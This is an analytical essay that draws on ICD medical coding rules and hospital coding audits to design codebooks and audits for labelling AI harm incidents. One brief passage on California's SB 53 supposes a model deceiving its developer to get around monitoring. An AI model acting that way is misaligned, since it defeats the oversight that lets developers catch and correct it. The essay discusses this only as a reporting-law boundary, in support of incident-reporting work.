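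The codebook also needs a tie rule that always gives one answer. Annotators could choose the most severe harm on the scale. If two harms are equally severe, they would choose the one that affected more people. If those numbers are equal or unknown, they would choose whichever category comes first in a fixed list in the codebook. This works like the South African rule, except that the last step uses the codebook's list instead of the order in the source, because two news articles about the same incident may mention the harms in different orders.

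Suppose there was no attack, and discrimination and loss of privacy have the same severity score. The primary harm is loss of privacy, because it affected 240 people and discrimination affected 60. If the articles gave no numbers, the primary harm would be whichever of the two came first in the list. Choosing by list order would inflate the totals for categories near the top, so the database should record which step decided each case. Anyone making a chart could then leave out these arbitrary choices or count them separately.

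Annotators could record the severity and the number of people affected for every harm, and a short program could then apply the rule to pick the primary harm, much as Iris does for deaths. Annotators might still disagree about the ratings, but any two who entered the same ratings would get the same primary harm. The database could also produce a second chart by number of people affected without anyone relabeling the incidents.

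## Which rules keep neighbouring categories apart?

Many ICD-10-CM codes have short notes on how to handle neighbouring conditions. Some notes forbid coders to use two codes together, some permit it, and others set the order of the codes. Further rules cover missing details and uncertain diagnoses. AI harm taxonomies mostly define each category on its own, so annotators often must decide for themselves what to do when two definitions fit. Hospitals depend on the ICD's rules every day, but there is little evidence on how much any single rule improves agreement.

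### Two kinds of exclusion

Under some codes, the Tabular List has inclusion terms, which are conditions that belong to that code. They may be synonyms of the code's title, and they may not cover every condition in the code. Exclusion notes list conditions that belong elsewhere, and CMS and NCHS distinguish two types.

An Excludes1 note means "NOT CODED HERE!", and coders should never use the excluded code together with the code above the note. It applies to conditions that can't occur together, such as the form of a disease that a patient is born with and the form that develops later.

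An Excludes1 note normally stops two codes from being used together, but it doesn't apply when the conditions are unrelated. Code F45.8, "other somatoform disorders", covers physical complaints with a psychological origin, including teeth grinding, and has an Excludes1 note for G47.63, the code for teeth grinding during sleep. A patient who grinds their teeth therefore gets only one of the two codes. However, F45.8 also covers painful periods with a psychological cause, so a patient who has those and also grinds their teeth at night gets both codes. If it isn't clear whether two conditions are related, the coder has to ask the doctor.

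An Excludes2 note means that the excluded condition is not part of the code, but a patient may have both, in which case the coder can use both codes. The hiring tool described earlier would fit this rule because exposing applicants' files is not a form of discrimination, but one incident can involve both.

Without an Excludes1 note, a coder might count one complaint twice. An Excludes2 note prevents the opposite mistake, leaving out a second condition because the first code seems to cover it.

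### Conditions that belong together

Some diseases cause others, and the ICD often fixes the order in which coders list them. For example, Parkinson's disease can cause dementia. The dementia code has a "code first" note for the underlying disease, whose code has a matching "use additional code" note. The coder lists Parkinson's disease (G20) first and dementia (F02.80 or F02.81) second. This kind of dementia code can never be the principal diagnosis, so two coders who both recognise the link have no choice about the order. A weaker note, "code also", means that two codes may be needed, but their order depends on the circumstances of the visit.

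In other cases, one combination code covers two conditions. Pneumonia caused by the resistant bacterium MRSA has the code J15.212, and coders must not add the separate code for an MRSA infection. They add a second code only if the combination code lacks a necessary detail.

Combination codes can handle overlap between categories. For example, category I11 is for high blood pressure with heart disease, and I12 is for high blood pressure with chronic kidney disease. A patient with all three conditions gets a code from I13 instead of one from I11 and another from I12.

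OpenAI's categories "hate/threatening" and "harassment/threatening" resemble I11 and I12, but OpenAI has no equivalent of I13 for a threat that is both hateful and harassing. It could add one, but combined categories soon become unwieldy, since four basic harms can form 11 combinations of two or more. It is simpler to give each harm its own label and let annotators use several.

The ICD also has a rule that coders treat two conditions as related when the classification links them with the word "with", unless the doctor clearly states that they are unrelated. A patient with high blood pressure and heart failure therefore gets a code for hypertensive heart disease, plus one for the type of heart failure. This probably helps coders agree, since they don't have to judge what caused the heart failure. But some of these patients will have heart failure for another reason that the doctor didn't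 mention, and they will be counted in the statistics as cases caused by high blood pressure.

Other rules tell coders not to assume a causal link. A patient on a ventilator who has pneumonia gets the code for ventilator-associated pneumonia only if the doctor has connected the two. But for injuries around the time of a hurricane, coders assume the hurricane was responsible if the record is unclear. Either default can lead two coders to the same answer, but the choice of default raises or lowers the number of cases counted.

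An AI incident database also needs a default for whether annotators should presume a causal link. Suppose an article reports that a company used a hiring tool and hired few women, but doesn't connect the two. If annotators presumed a link, the database would include many discrimination cases in which the tool may have played no part. Requiring a source that makes the connection seems safer.

### Missing details and symptoms

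Coders use an "other" code when the record gives a detail that has no code of its own, such as a rare cause of pneumonia that the ICD doesn't list. They use the similar-looking "unspecified" code when the record doesn't give enough detail, for example when the doctor writes only "pneumonia".

Some ICD categories have no "unspecified" code, so their "other" code may have to serve both purposes. A harm taxonomy should have a separate code for each. Many "other" cases suggest that the taxonomy needs a new category, while many "unspecified" cases suggest that the reports are too vague. If both kinds of case share a code, the developers can't tell which problem they have.

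Coders don't always keep the two apart, as the Canadian disagreements over chest pain showed. Peng and colleagues also found many disagreements about the level of detail. For example, one coder chose "allergy, unspecified" where the other chose a code for adverse food reactions. Doctors' vague notes may explain some of these disagreements, and defining the codes better would not prevent those.

Other boundary problems in the Canadian data were less obvious. In 16.5% of the disagreements, one coder had recorded a symptom and the other a related diagnosis. In 11.8%, the coders chose clearly different codes for similar conditions, such as an injured back muscle and low back pain. In 10.8%, the conditions were different but related, such as two heart rhythm disorders.

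Under the American rules, coders leave out a symptom if it is a routine part of a disease that the doctor has diagnosed. They record symptoms that are not routine for the disease or that still have no diagnosis.

A harm codebook could apply the same rule to the distress of rejected job applicants. Most people who suffer discrimination are upset by it, so annotators would treat ordinary distress as part of the discrimination. They would add "psychological harm" only if the article reported something more, such as an applicant who needed treatment for depression. This would leave annotators fewer minor harms to disagree about.

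### When the diagnosis is only probable

If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" for a hospital inpatient, the rules require the coder to record pneumonia. For an outpatient, the coder records only what is certain, such as a cough and a fever.

CMS and NCHS justify the hospital rule by saying that the tests and first treatments for a suspected disease are much like those for an established one. That makes sense if the codes are meant to reflect the hospital's work, but less sense for counting how many people had pneumonia, because the hospital figures include unconfirmed cases and the outpatient figures don't.

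For a few infections, including HIV, Zika, COVID-19 and certain types of influenza such as avian influenza, even hospital coders may record only confirmed cases. The doctor's statement is enough to confirm a case, without a positive test in the record. For "probable" COVID-19, coders record the symptoms, and for "probable" avian influenza, they use a broader category for influenza from an unidentified virus. CMS and NCHS don't explain why they chose these infections, but false cases would be especially misleading when health agencies are tracking an outbreak.

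American coders can also record uncertainty without changing the diagnosis code. They mark whether each condition was present on admission, and besides "yes" and "no" they can answer "U" if the record doesn't contain enough information or "W" if the doctor cannot determine the answer. An AI incident database could likewise record the type of harm separately from the strength of the evidence. Users could then count all the alleged harms or only the established ones.

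### Sepsis, where the rules pile up

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection. It is hard to code because it overlaps with both the infection that causes it and the organ failure it can cause.

A patient with sepsis gets a code for the infection throughout the body, or A41.9 if the doctor hasn't identified the organism. Severe sepsis needs at least two codes, one for the infection and one from group R65.2, plus codes for the failing organs. Coders can use R65.2 only if the organ failure is associated with the sepsis. The "with" rule normally lets coders assume such a connection, but CMS and NCHS make an explicit exception here, so coders can't assume it.

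The order of the codes depends on when the sepsis develops. If a patient is admitted for both sepsis and pneumonia, sepsis is coded first. If the patient is admitted with pneumonia and develops sepsis later, pneumonia is coded first. Other rules cover sepsis after surgery, after a burn, in pregnancy and in newborns.

Even this does not settle every case. In the two pages on ordinary and severe sepsis, CMS and NCHS refer five times to asking the doctor. One reason to ask is the word "urosepsis", which some doctors write for an infection that starts in the urinary tract. It has no code, and coders must not assume that it means sepsis. Annotators of AI incidents usually have nobody to ask, so a codebook that relied on such questions as much as the sepsis rules do would leave them unable to settle some cases.

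The count of sepsis cases also depends on which codes a researcher includes. Suppose doctors diagnose sepsis in 100 hospital patients, and sepsis is the reason for admission in 60. Organs fail in 45 of the 100, and the doctors attribute the failure to sepsis in 30 and to another illness in 15. Even if the coders make no mistakes, a researcher who counts every sepsis code finds 100 cases, one who counts only principal diagnoses finds 60, and one who counts only severe sepsis finds 30.

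Doctors' own definitions also affect the counts, because coders follow the doctor's diagnosis and not the clinical criteria behind it. One doctor may diagnose sepsis in any patient whose infection causes a high fever and a racing pulse, while another waits for signs of organ failure, so they would produce different sepsis counts from identical patients. If doctors began to diagnose sepsis more readily in patients who arrive with pneumonia, fewer of those patients would have pneumonia as their principal diagnosis, even though just as many had the disease.

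### Boundary rules in AI taxonomies

MLCommons once wrote notes that resemble the ICD's. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an early version of the AILuminate benchmark, includes a table with rules for the "deconfliction" of hazard categories. Violence against oneself belongs under suicide and self-harm, not violent crimes. Sexual crimes belong under sex-related crimes even if they involve physical violence, unless the victim is under 18, in which case they belong under child sexual exploitation. A sexual assault on a child could fit three categories, but under these rules every annotator should choose child sexual exploitation.

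MLCommons' rules for separating neighbouring categories work like Excludes1 notes, because it wanted its categories to be mutually exclusive. It was also considering tags for later versions, so that one test item could belong to several categories.

The hazard definitions in *AILuminate* have no such column. They put hate-motivated violence under violent crimes, threats and intimidation under nonviolent crimes, sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, and demeaning people for their sensitive personal characteristics under hate. A single reply could easily fit two of these categories. This isn't a problem for the human raters, who only decide whether a reply is unacceptable, but anyone using the definitions to sort incidents would need more rules.

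*AILuminate* does have detailed rules about the boundary between harmful and harmless replies. Demeaning someone for their profession or political affiliation does not count as hate. A reply may contain publicly available information about a person, but not private details that could endanger their safety or money, such as a home address or bank account number. Raters tend to mark truly ambiguous content as harmless, and they flag a reply for further review if they can't decide. Hospital coders, by contrast, record pneumonia when they read "probable pneumonia".

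*BeaverTails* (2023), a large dataset in which one chatbot answer can carry several harm labels, defines neighbouring categories broadly and without exclusion notes. Hate speech is intense hostility or violence towards an individual or group based on characteristics such as race or religion. The discrimination category also covers stereotypes and "injustice", which includes violating people's rights. Privacy violation covers unauthorized access to personal data and its disclosure. Many people consider privacy a right, so an annotator could reasonably label a leak of applicants' files as an injustice even if nobody had suffered discrimination.

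Other developers have added something like inclusion terms. *ProGuard* (2025), which describes a safety classifier for text and images, lists synonyms under its categories. It puts "unauthorized data collection" and "disclosure of personal information" under privacy, and "harassment causing psychological distress" under psychological harm. Such lists help an annotator find a category, but they don't settle whether a second one also applies. If a harassing message insults the victim's religion, the annotator must still decide whether to add a discrimination label.

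Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, tried to prevent overlap through the design of their taxonomy, which has 66 types of harm in 11 categories. To test the categories, they imagined removing each one and found that, in every case, some harms could no longer be expressed without losing their moral meaning.

This test shows at most that each category is needed, not that annotators can tell the categories apart. Hate speech and harassment would probably both pass, even though they overlap. Of the 66 types, surveillance and privacy fall under technological harm, while losses of social, financial and medical privacy fall under harm to a person's reputation or identity. An annotator classifying a leaked job application could justify choosing several of these types.

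### Merging categories or linking look-alikes

Another response to overlap is to merge the categories. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine existing datasets, including BeaverTails, into one with 32,460 conversations. They first reduced the datasets' categories to 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. This left 15 categories, including "Hate Speech, Discrimination, & Harassment".

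After the merge, about 35% of the unsafe conversations still belonged to more than one category. Among those with a single label, the merged category was the largest, at 21%. That label doesn't show how many of these conversations involved a slur, an unfair decision or a threat to one person.

Frequent co-occurrence is a weak reason to merge two harms. High blood pressure and kidney disease often occur together, and the ICD has a combination code for them, but it also keeps a separate code for each. The hiring tool discriminates without sending anyone a hateful message, and a stranger can post a slur without making any decision about the victim. An Excludes2 note would keep the two labels separate while letting annotators use both when both apply.

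*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups AILuminate's 12 hazards differently, putting hate with defamation as attacks on an identifiable target, and privacy with intellectual property as information that should not leak. It does this because some hazards had too few training examples and others had similar features for a classifier to detect. This grouping may produce a better classifier, but its counts are hard to compare with others because a slur shares a category with an unfair hiring decision in one scheme and with a false accusation of fraud in the other.

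A project that must merge categories should do so only in its published charts and keep the narrower labels in its data, because splitting a merged category later means labelling every case again.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instead adds detail at the boundaries. It describes a safety classifier that checks users' requests under 46 written policies, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists legitimate uses that a classifier could easily mistake for it. The arson list includes fire investigation and fire science education. The arson subcategory also lists words that harmful and harmless requests share, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern".

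The developers used these links to generate pairs of training requests, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and vocabulary. The policy on violence also covers figures of speech such as "kill it in the market". Harmless requests close to a boundary make up 48% of the training data, and harmful requests make up 35%.

These links are like Excludes1 notes between a harm and its harmless look-alikes, but they don't separate one harm from another. HaloGuard has separate policies for hate speech and harassment, and each training example has one primary label, so someone or something still had to choose a label for a message that fits both.

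### Four codebook entries

The entries below adapt the ICD's rules for a small AI codebook. They cover discrimination and privacy violation, the two harms the hiring tool caused. "Never for the same act" works like Excludes1, with the same exception, so annotators can use both codes if an incident involves two separate acts. "Can go with" works like Excludes2.

| | Discrimination | Privacy violation |
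|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system, or someone using one, treats people worse because of a protected characteristic | A person or an AI system obtains, uses or reveals personal information without permission |
| Inclusion terms | Biased hiring or lending; refusal of service; higher prices for one group | Leaked files; secret tracking; unauthorized data collection |
| Never for the same act | Hostile words without unequal treatment (use hate speech) | False statements about a person (use defamation) |
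| Can go with | Privacy violation | Discrimination; harassment |
| Specific codes | Ethnicity, sex, religion, disability, age | Contact details, health, finances, passwords |
| "Other" code | The source names a characteristic that has no code, such as marital status | The source names a type of information that has no code, such as school grades |
| "Unspecified" code | The source mentions only "bias" | The source mentions only "personal data" |

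Hate speech and harassment need more care because one message can be both.

| | Hate speech | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A message insults or threatens people by referring to a protected characteristic | A message threatens or humiliates an identifiable person |
| Inclusion terms | Slurs; claims that a group is less than human; calls to attack a group | Threats; repeated insults; stalking by message |
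| Never for the same act | Unequal treatment (use discrimination); hateful words quoted to report or condemn them (no harm code) | Criticism of a person's work without threats or insults (no harm code) |
| Can go with | Harassment | Hate speech; privacy violation |
| Specific codes | Ethnicity, sex, religion, disability, age | Threat, humiliation, stalking |
| "Other" code | The source names a characteristic that has no code, such as caste | The source describes a form that has no code, such as impersonation |
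| "Unspecified" code | The source mentions only "hateful posts" | The source mentions only "online abuse" |

Annotators decide separately whether each message insults or threatens people by referring to a protected characteristic and whether it threatens or humiliates an identifiable person. If it does both, they use both codes. They don't have to judge whether an insult to one believer expresses hostility towards the whole religion.

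The codebook also needs a rule for alleged harm. Annotators would mark a harm "established" if the company admits it, a court or regulator confirms it, or the annotators can see it directly. They would mark it "alleged" if an identifiable source makes a specific claim, even if the company denies it. They would not assign a harm code if a source only speculates that a system could cause harm.

Suppose the employer denies rejecting applicants because of their ethnic group but admits that the tool exposed their names and addresses. Suppose also that someone sends this message to a member of a religious minority: "Your religion is a disease. I know which bus you take, so watch your back." The table shows the closest categories in four existing schemes, followed by the codes from the new entries. The existing schemes are for labelling text, so they fit the hiring tool only approximately.

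| Scheme | Hiring tool | Message |
|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | Privacy; no category for discrimination | Hate; nonviolent crimes, which include threats |
| *BeaverTails* | Discrimination, stereotype, injustice; privacy violation | Hate speech |
| Mo and colleagues | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; perhaps sensitive information | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Bias and stereotyping; privacy violations | Hate speech; harassment and bullying |
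| New entries | Discrimination (ethnicity), alleged; privacy violation (contact details), established | Hate speech (religion), established; harassment (threat), established |

At least one of the older schemes catches each harm that the new entries cover. The advantage of the new entries is that they require both codes, so an annotator who assigns only "discrimination" or "hate speech" has made an identifiable mistake. They also record that the evidence for discrimination is weaker than the evidence for the leak. If the article had mentioned only "personal data", the second code for the hiring tool would have been "privacy violation, unspecified".

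Some messages would still be hard to classify. If the sender had written only the first sentence, for example, annotators could still disagree about whether it humiliates the recipient. For such messages, a searchable record of past decisions would probably help more than another rule.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

The exclusion notes, the sequencing notes and the "with" rule seem to be supported only by practice. The hospital studies measured how well coders agreed under a whole classification, and none removed one kind of note to see what changed. Coders may also fail to follow a clear rule. Ontario's coders had a clear instruction to put chronic lung disease before pneumonia, and some still reversed the order.

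There is a little more evidence about "other" and "unspecified" categories. Peng and colleagues show that coders confuse these codes, and the Swiss study of general practitioners' notes found lower agreement on two "other" categories than on well-defined diseases. Neither study tested whether stricter definitions would fix this.

On seven public sets of prompts, HaloGuard's smaller model missed an average of 9.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Those scores depend on the training data, the model and the links to look-alikes, so they don't show how much the links contributed. They also measure only how well the model separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, not how well it distinguishes hate speech from harassment.

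The four codebook entries are untested. A project could give one group of annotators only the definitions and another group the full entries, then have both label the same messages, including many near the boundary between categories. The "can go with" row is worth testing separately because it encourages annotators to use more labels. If only some annotators remember to add the second label, agreement on whole sets of labels could fall even though the labels describe the messages better.

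## What do audits find, and do they make coding more consistent?

American auditors who recoded a national sample of hospital stays from 1985 found the wrong payment group in roughly one stay in five, and most of these errors led to overpayment. A similar sample from 1988 had fewer errors, and about half of them led to underpayment. Audits may have helped, but hospitals also had more experience with the payment system by then. Both samples measure how often hospitals agreed with auditors, so they don't show whether coders agreed more with each other.

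### How an audit works

Auditors can check a random sample of cases or look for suspicious ones. Only the random sample shows how common errors are, because a search for suspicious cases can turn up many errors even at a careful hospital.

The 1985 sample was a random selection of hospital stays covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. The auditors worked for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General (OIG), which looks for fraud and waste in federal health programmes. According to HHS OIG's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), they picked 239 hospitals and up to 30 stays from each, and obtained 7,050 of the 7,076 records they wanted, a few of them by legal order.

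A second coder then codes each record. In the 1985 sample, clerks taped over the hospital's codes so the second coder couldn't see them. Official software turned the new codes into a payment group. If that group differed from the one Medicare had paid for, a physician read the record without knowing the codes, and a committee of physicians settled the most complex cases.

Auditors also have to define error. For the error rate in this study, a stay counted as an error only if its payment group changed, and the coders had instructions to ignore honest differences of judgement. A wrong code that didn't change the group didn't count, although it could still mislead a researcher looking for patients with a particular disease.

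If the audit carries a penalty, the hospital usually has to repay money. Suppose auditors check 200 of a hospital's 10,000 stays and find $30,000 in overpayments. They could ask for the $30,000, or they could extrapolate, assuming that the unchecked stays have errors at the same rate, and ask for $1.5 million. Each $1,000 error would then cost the hospital $50,000, so it would have a strong reason to appeal.

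Appeals can correct an auditor's mistakes, but the share that succeed is a poor measure of how often auditors are wrong. Hospitals choose which findings to contest, and they will mostly contest the ones they expect to get overturned.

### Measuring accuracy or recovering money

The Canadian Institute for Health Information recoded 14,500 Ontario stays to measure data quality. Such an audit has to look for missing codes as well as codes that the record doesn't support.

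Audits meant to recover money have a narrower aim. For example, American auditors check whether medical records support the diagnoses that private insurers have reported to Medicare. A diagnosis that an insurer forgot to report costs the government nothing, so auditors have less reason to look for it, and their results don't measure how complete the data are.

Both kinds of audit compare codes with the record, so a well-documented misdiagnosis will pass.

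### Which way the errors went

In the 1985 sample, 61.7% of the payment-group errors led Medicare to overpay the hospital, whereas random errors would have done so about half the time. Studies of records from before October 1983, when Medicare began to pay by group, had found more errors but no significant bias towards overpayment. Hospitals therefore seem to have coded more accurately once codes determined their income, but also more in their own favour. The auditors didn't investigate whether this was deliberate.

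Small hospitals made the most errors, in 23.6% of stays, but their errors were no more likely to cause overpayments than those of large hospitals. A shortage of trained staff may explain how many errors a hospital made, while the payment system explains whether those errors raised or lowered its payments.

Listing diagnoses in the wrong order caused 27% of the errors in the sample. HHS OIG gives the example of a patient with chronic lung disease who came in for treatment of acute bronchitis. The rules required the bronchitis to be listed first, which gave the stay a payment weight of 0.7996. Listing the lung disease first raised the weight to 1.0412, so the hospital received about 30% more.

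The largest group of errors, 48%, began with the doctor's choice of diagnosis or procedure. Coders were supposed to read the whole chart and tell the doctor if the principal diagnosis didn't fit the rules. Some didn't know this was their job, some were afraid to confront a doctor, and others were under pressure to get the bill out. In some hospitals, coders worked only from the front sheet, so they couldn't notice the problem.

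### Fewer errors three years later

In HHS OIG's *National DRG Validation Study Update*, coders recoded 2,451 Medicare stays from 1988, again without seeing the hospitals' codes. The share in the wrong payment group was 14.7%, compared with a published figure of 20.8% for 1985.

About two fifths of this drop comes from a change in how the auditors calculated the rate. The 1985 figure gives each hospital equal weight, so the many small hospitals, which had the most errors but few patients, raise it. The 1988 figure gives each stay equal weight. For 1985, the auditors also estimated that 1.5 million of 8.3 million stays had the wrong payment, or about 18%, which is a fairer comparison with 14.7%.

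| | 1985 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the wrong payment group | about 18% | 14.7% |
| Share of these errors that overpaid the hospital | 61.7% | 50.7% |
| Stays with an overpayment | about 11% | about 7.5% |
| Stays with an underpayment | about 7% | about 7% |

Overpayments became less common, while underpayments stayed about as common as before. If coders had simply become more skilled, both should have fallen. The pattern fits better with hospitals becoming more careful not to overclaim, as they might if they expected checks. Independent review groups called Peer Review Organizations were examining hospitals' Medicare claims throughout this period, and they too had been new to the payment system in 1985.

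This is only weak evidence that the reviews worked, because there was no comparison group of hospitals without them. The agency that ran Medicare also credited experience and training. The payment groups had also changed, and the 1988 sample left out births, children and psychiatric stays. Hospitals couldn't supply 8.5% of the records for 1988, compared with 0.4% for 1985, and the missing records may have had more errors.

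HHS OIG suggests that requiring doctors to sign a statement that the diagnoses were correct also helped, by discouraging them from choosing diagnoses that paid too much. But doctors were already signing these statements in 1985, so the requirement alone can't explain a change between the two samples.

Reviews didn't stop every kind of self-serving error. When a hospital wrongly listed a secondary diagnosis first, it was still overpaid in 66.7% of cases. When the doctor chose the wrong diagnosis, the hospital was overpaid in only 43.2% of cases, so the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

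The overpayments and underpayments also nearly cancelled out. Nationally, the auditors estimated about $2.6 billion of each, with a difference of only about $70 million, or 0.1% of the $52 billion that Medicare paid hospitals under this system. The net figure alone would have made the coding look almost perfect, even though one stay in seven was in the wrong group.

### Auditors disagree too

An audit treats the auditor's code as correct, so it matters how often a second auditor would choose the same code. In the 1985 study, a different technician recoded 5% of the records without seeing the first technician's codes. HHS OIG reports "no significant discrepancies", which doesn't show how often the two technicians' codes matched.

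The Ontario study described earlier is more informative. Two auditors working independently disagreed with each other on the main diagnosis about half as often as auditors disagreed with hospitals. So much of what looked like hospital error would probably have remained even if auditors had done the original coding.

The choice of auditor can also change the result for a hospital. If the hospitals in the Tasmanian study had been fined for each code judged incorrect, they would have paid three times as much under the physician's audit as under the nurse's audit of the same work.

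Asking more experts to review disputed records helps, but it can bias the error rate. In both American studies, extra reviewers examined only the records on which the first auditor and the hospital disagreed about the payment group, so they could clear the hospital of an error but couldn't find errors that the hospital and the first auditor had both made. The published error rates are therefore probably a little too low. Sending the reviewers some records on which the hospital and the first auditor agreed would have shown by how much.

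### Newer results from China and the United States

*Assessing ICD Data Quality and Its Impact on DRG Payments* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier evaluation of Chinese coding in which the median error rate was 12.9% for all diagnoses and 24.7% for the primary diagnosis.

Their own audit covers 350 charts from a women's and children's hospital in Guangdong, where doctors assign the first codes and professional coders then correct them. Two specialists from the hospital's quality department recoded the charts without knowing who had coded them, then discussed their disagreements. Across departments, the doctors' error rates ranged from 40.3% to 65.1% and the coders' from 12.2% to 23.6%, so the coders' corrections removed many errors.

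Some of the errors left after the coders' corrections favoured the hospital, and others would have lost it money. The coders' version would have led to overpayment for 26.1% of obstetrics charts and underpayment for 64.6% of newborn charts. Zhang and colleagues point out that both departments have many special coding rules. Difficult rules seem a likelier cause of the newborn errors than deliberate overbilling, since the hospital would have been underpaid for most of those charts.

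Current American figures are much larger but not directly comparable, because they measure improper payments. MedPAC (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts these payments in the 2025 financial year at $28.8 billion for traditional Medicare and $23.7 billion for Medicare Advantage, which private insurers provide. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B* gives the rates as 6.55% of traditional Medicare payments, down from 7.66% a year earlier, and 6.09% for Medicare Advantage, up from 5.61%.

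These rates measure improper payments, not coding errors. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that improper payments include underpayments and payments with too little information to judge, and that they don't measure fraud. The total for traditional Medicare also covers much more than hospital stays. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 figure of only about $254 million for upcoding in Medicare's hospital inpatient payments.

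Coding matters more directly in Medicare Advantage because the government pays insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

The rules for recovering such money are unsettled. In 2023, CMS issued a rule that let it extrapolate from audited members to a whole plan. According to Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025), a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025, in a case brought by the insurer Humana. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* explains that the court objected to the procedure, because CMS had justified the final rule with reasons that were not in its proposal and insurers had no chance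 to respond to them.

The dispute was partly about what counts as an error. CMS sets its payments to insurers using diagnoses from traditional Medicare, and some of those diagnoses lack support in the records too. Insurers wanted auditors to allow for this background level of error before demanding money back, and CMS refused. An auditor of AI harm labels would face a similar question if a regulator compared a company's labels with an industry average that nobody had checked.

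CMS appealed the ruling, and in November 2026 it proposed new audit rules. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS expects the rules to recover about $9 billion for each year of payments. The proposal is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

### Data can drift while coders agree

Economists have studied upcoding through natural experiments, in which a rule change alters the reward for some codes but not others. One such change affected Medicare, where many payment groups came in pairs. Until October 1987, a patient was placed in the better-paid group of a pair for having a complication or being over 69. HHS OIG notes that age then stopped counting. For an older patient, the higher payment now depended on whether the coder recorded a complication.

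In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, Dafny (2005) studied the effects of this reform, which caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals shifted patients towards the codes whose prices had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that they also admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively, which suggests that hospitals were coding similar patients differently.

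Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, followed pneumonia and other respiratory infections from 1989 to 1996. The share of patients in the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit. The larger rise at converted hospitals probably reflects changes in coding, since a new owner is unlikely to have changed patients' illnesses that much.

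This growth began just after the 1988 sample, in which the auditors declared the bias towards overpayment "eliminated" but warned that the balance might not last. One good audit result therefore does not guarantee good results in later years if the incentive remains.

Agreement between coders wouldn't necessarily reveal this kind of drift. Suppose 30 of a hospital's 100 pneumonia records each year are vague enough to support either of two codes. One year, all its coders choose the lower-paying code for these 30. A consultant then points out that the other code is also allowed and pays more, and the next year they all choose that one. The coders agree perfectly in both years, yet the hospital appears to have 30 more patients with the higher-paying diagnosis.

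An auditor might not object either, because the records support both codes. HHS OIG distinguishes such "optimization", which breaks no rule, from improper coding. Someone has to compare the share of patients in each group over time or between hospitals to notice it. Even then, a rise may have an innocent cause. The average payment weight of Medicare stays rose by about 6% between 1984 and 1986, partly because simple cases had moved to outpatient clinics and hospitals had begun to record illnesses more thoroughly.

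### When a harm category sets a deadline

A harm label can determine what an AI company has to report, even though companies aren't paid more for particular labels. Sidhu and colleagues describe the deadlines for reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. A company has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents, such as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

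Suppose the stranger who found an applicant's address through the leaky hiring tool had killed the applicant. The Act covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", so the deadline for reporting the same facts would depend on how the tool's provider judged the cause. If the provider accepted that the leak indirectly led to the death, it would have 10 days to report. If it decided that the stranger alone was responsible, it could treat the case as a breach of rights and take 15 days.

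These deadlines have little practical effect so far. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, has postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027 or August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Companies and regulators could use the delay to agree on how to classify borderline cases.

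California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whether a developer must report depends on the law's four-part definition of such an incident, which New York has also adopted.

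Some of the boundaries are narrow. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the theft fits the part of the definition about weights only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer's own staff will usually be the first to decide whether an increase in risk is material.

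Hospitals gain from the more serious code, whereas an AI company will usually prefer the milder label, since a report can bring bad publicity and an investigation. Its staff can understate harm without lying if they choose the milder label whenever a case is doubtful. If several companies read "materially" in the same narrow way, their labels will agree, but the public record will still contain too few incidents.

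Such errors are also harder to find than upcoding. A hospital has to submit a claim to get paid, so auditors can sample from a complete list of claims. But if an AI company decides an event isn't reportable, the regulator may never hear of it.

### What an audit of harm labels would need

Auditors would therefore have to sample from the company's internal records, including events it decided not to report. Sampling only automatic alerts would not be enough, because Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The sample should also cover user complaints.

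An audit sample should be random within each group of events. Suppose a company logs 2,000 events in a year and reports 100 of them as serious. The auditors check all 100, along with 300 drawn at random from the other 1,900.

| | Reported as serious | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the year | 100 | 1,900 |
| Events the auditors check | 100 | 300 |
| Decisions they consider wrong | 5 | 6 |
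| Estimated wrong decisions in the year | 5 | 38 |

The company made about 43 wrong decisions out of 2,000, an error rate of only 2.2%, but it missed about 38 of the 133 events it should have reported, or 29%. Auditors should therefore publish the number of missed events separately from the number of events that were reported but shouldn't have been. They should also give the margin of error, because six mistakes in a sample of 300 are consistent with anything from about 14 to 82 missed events in the year.

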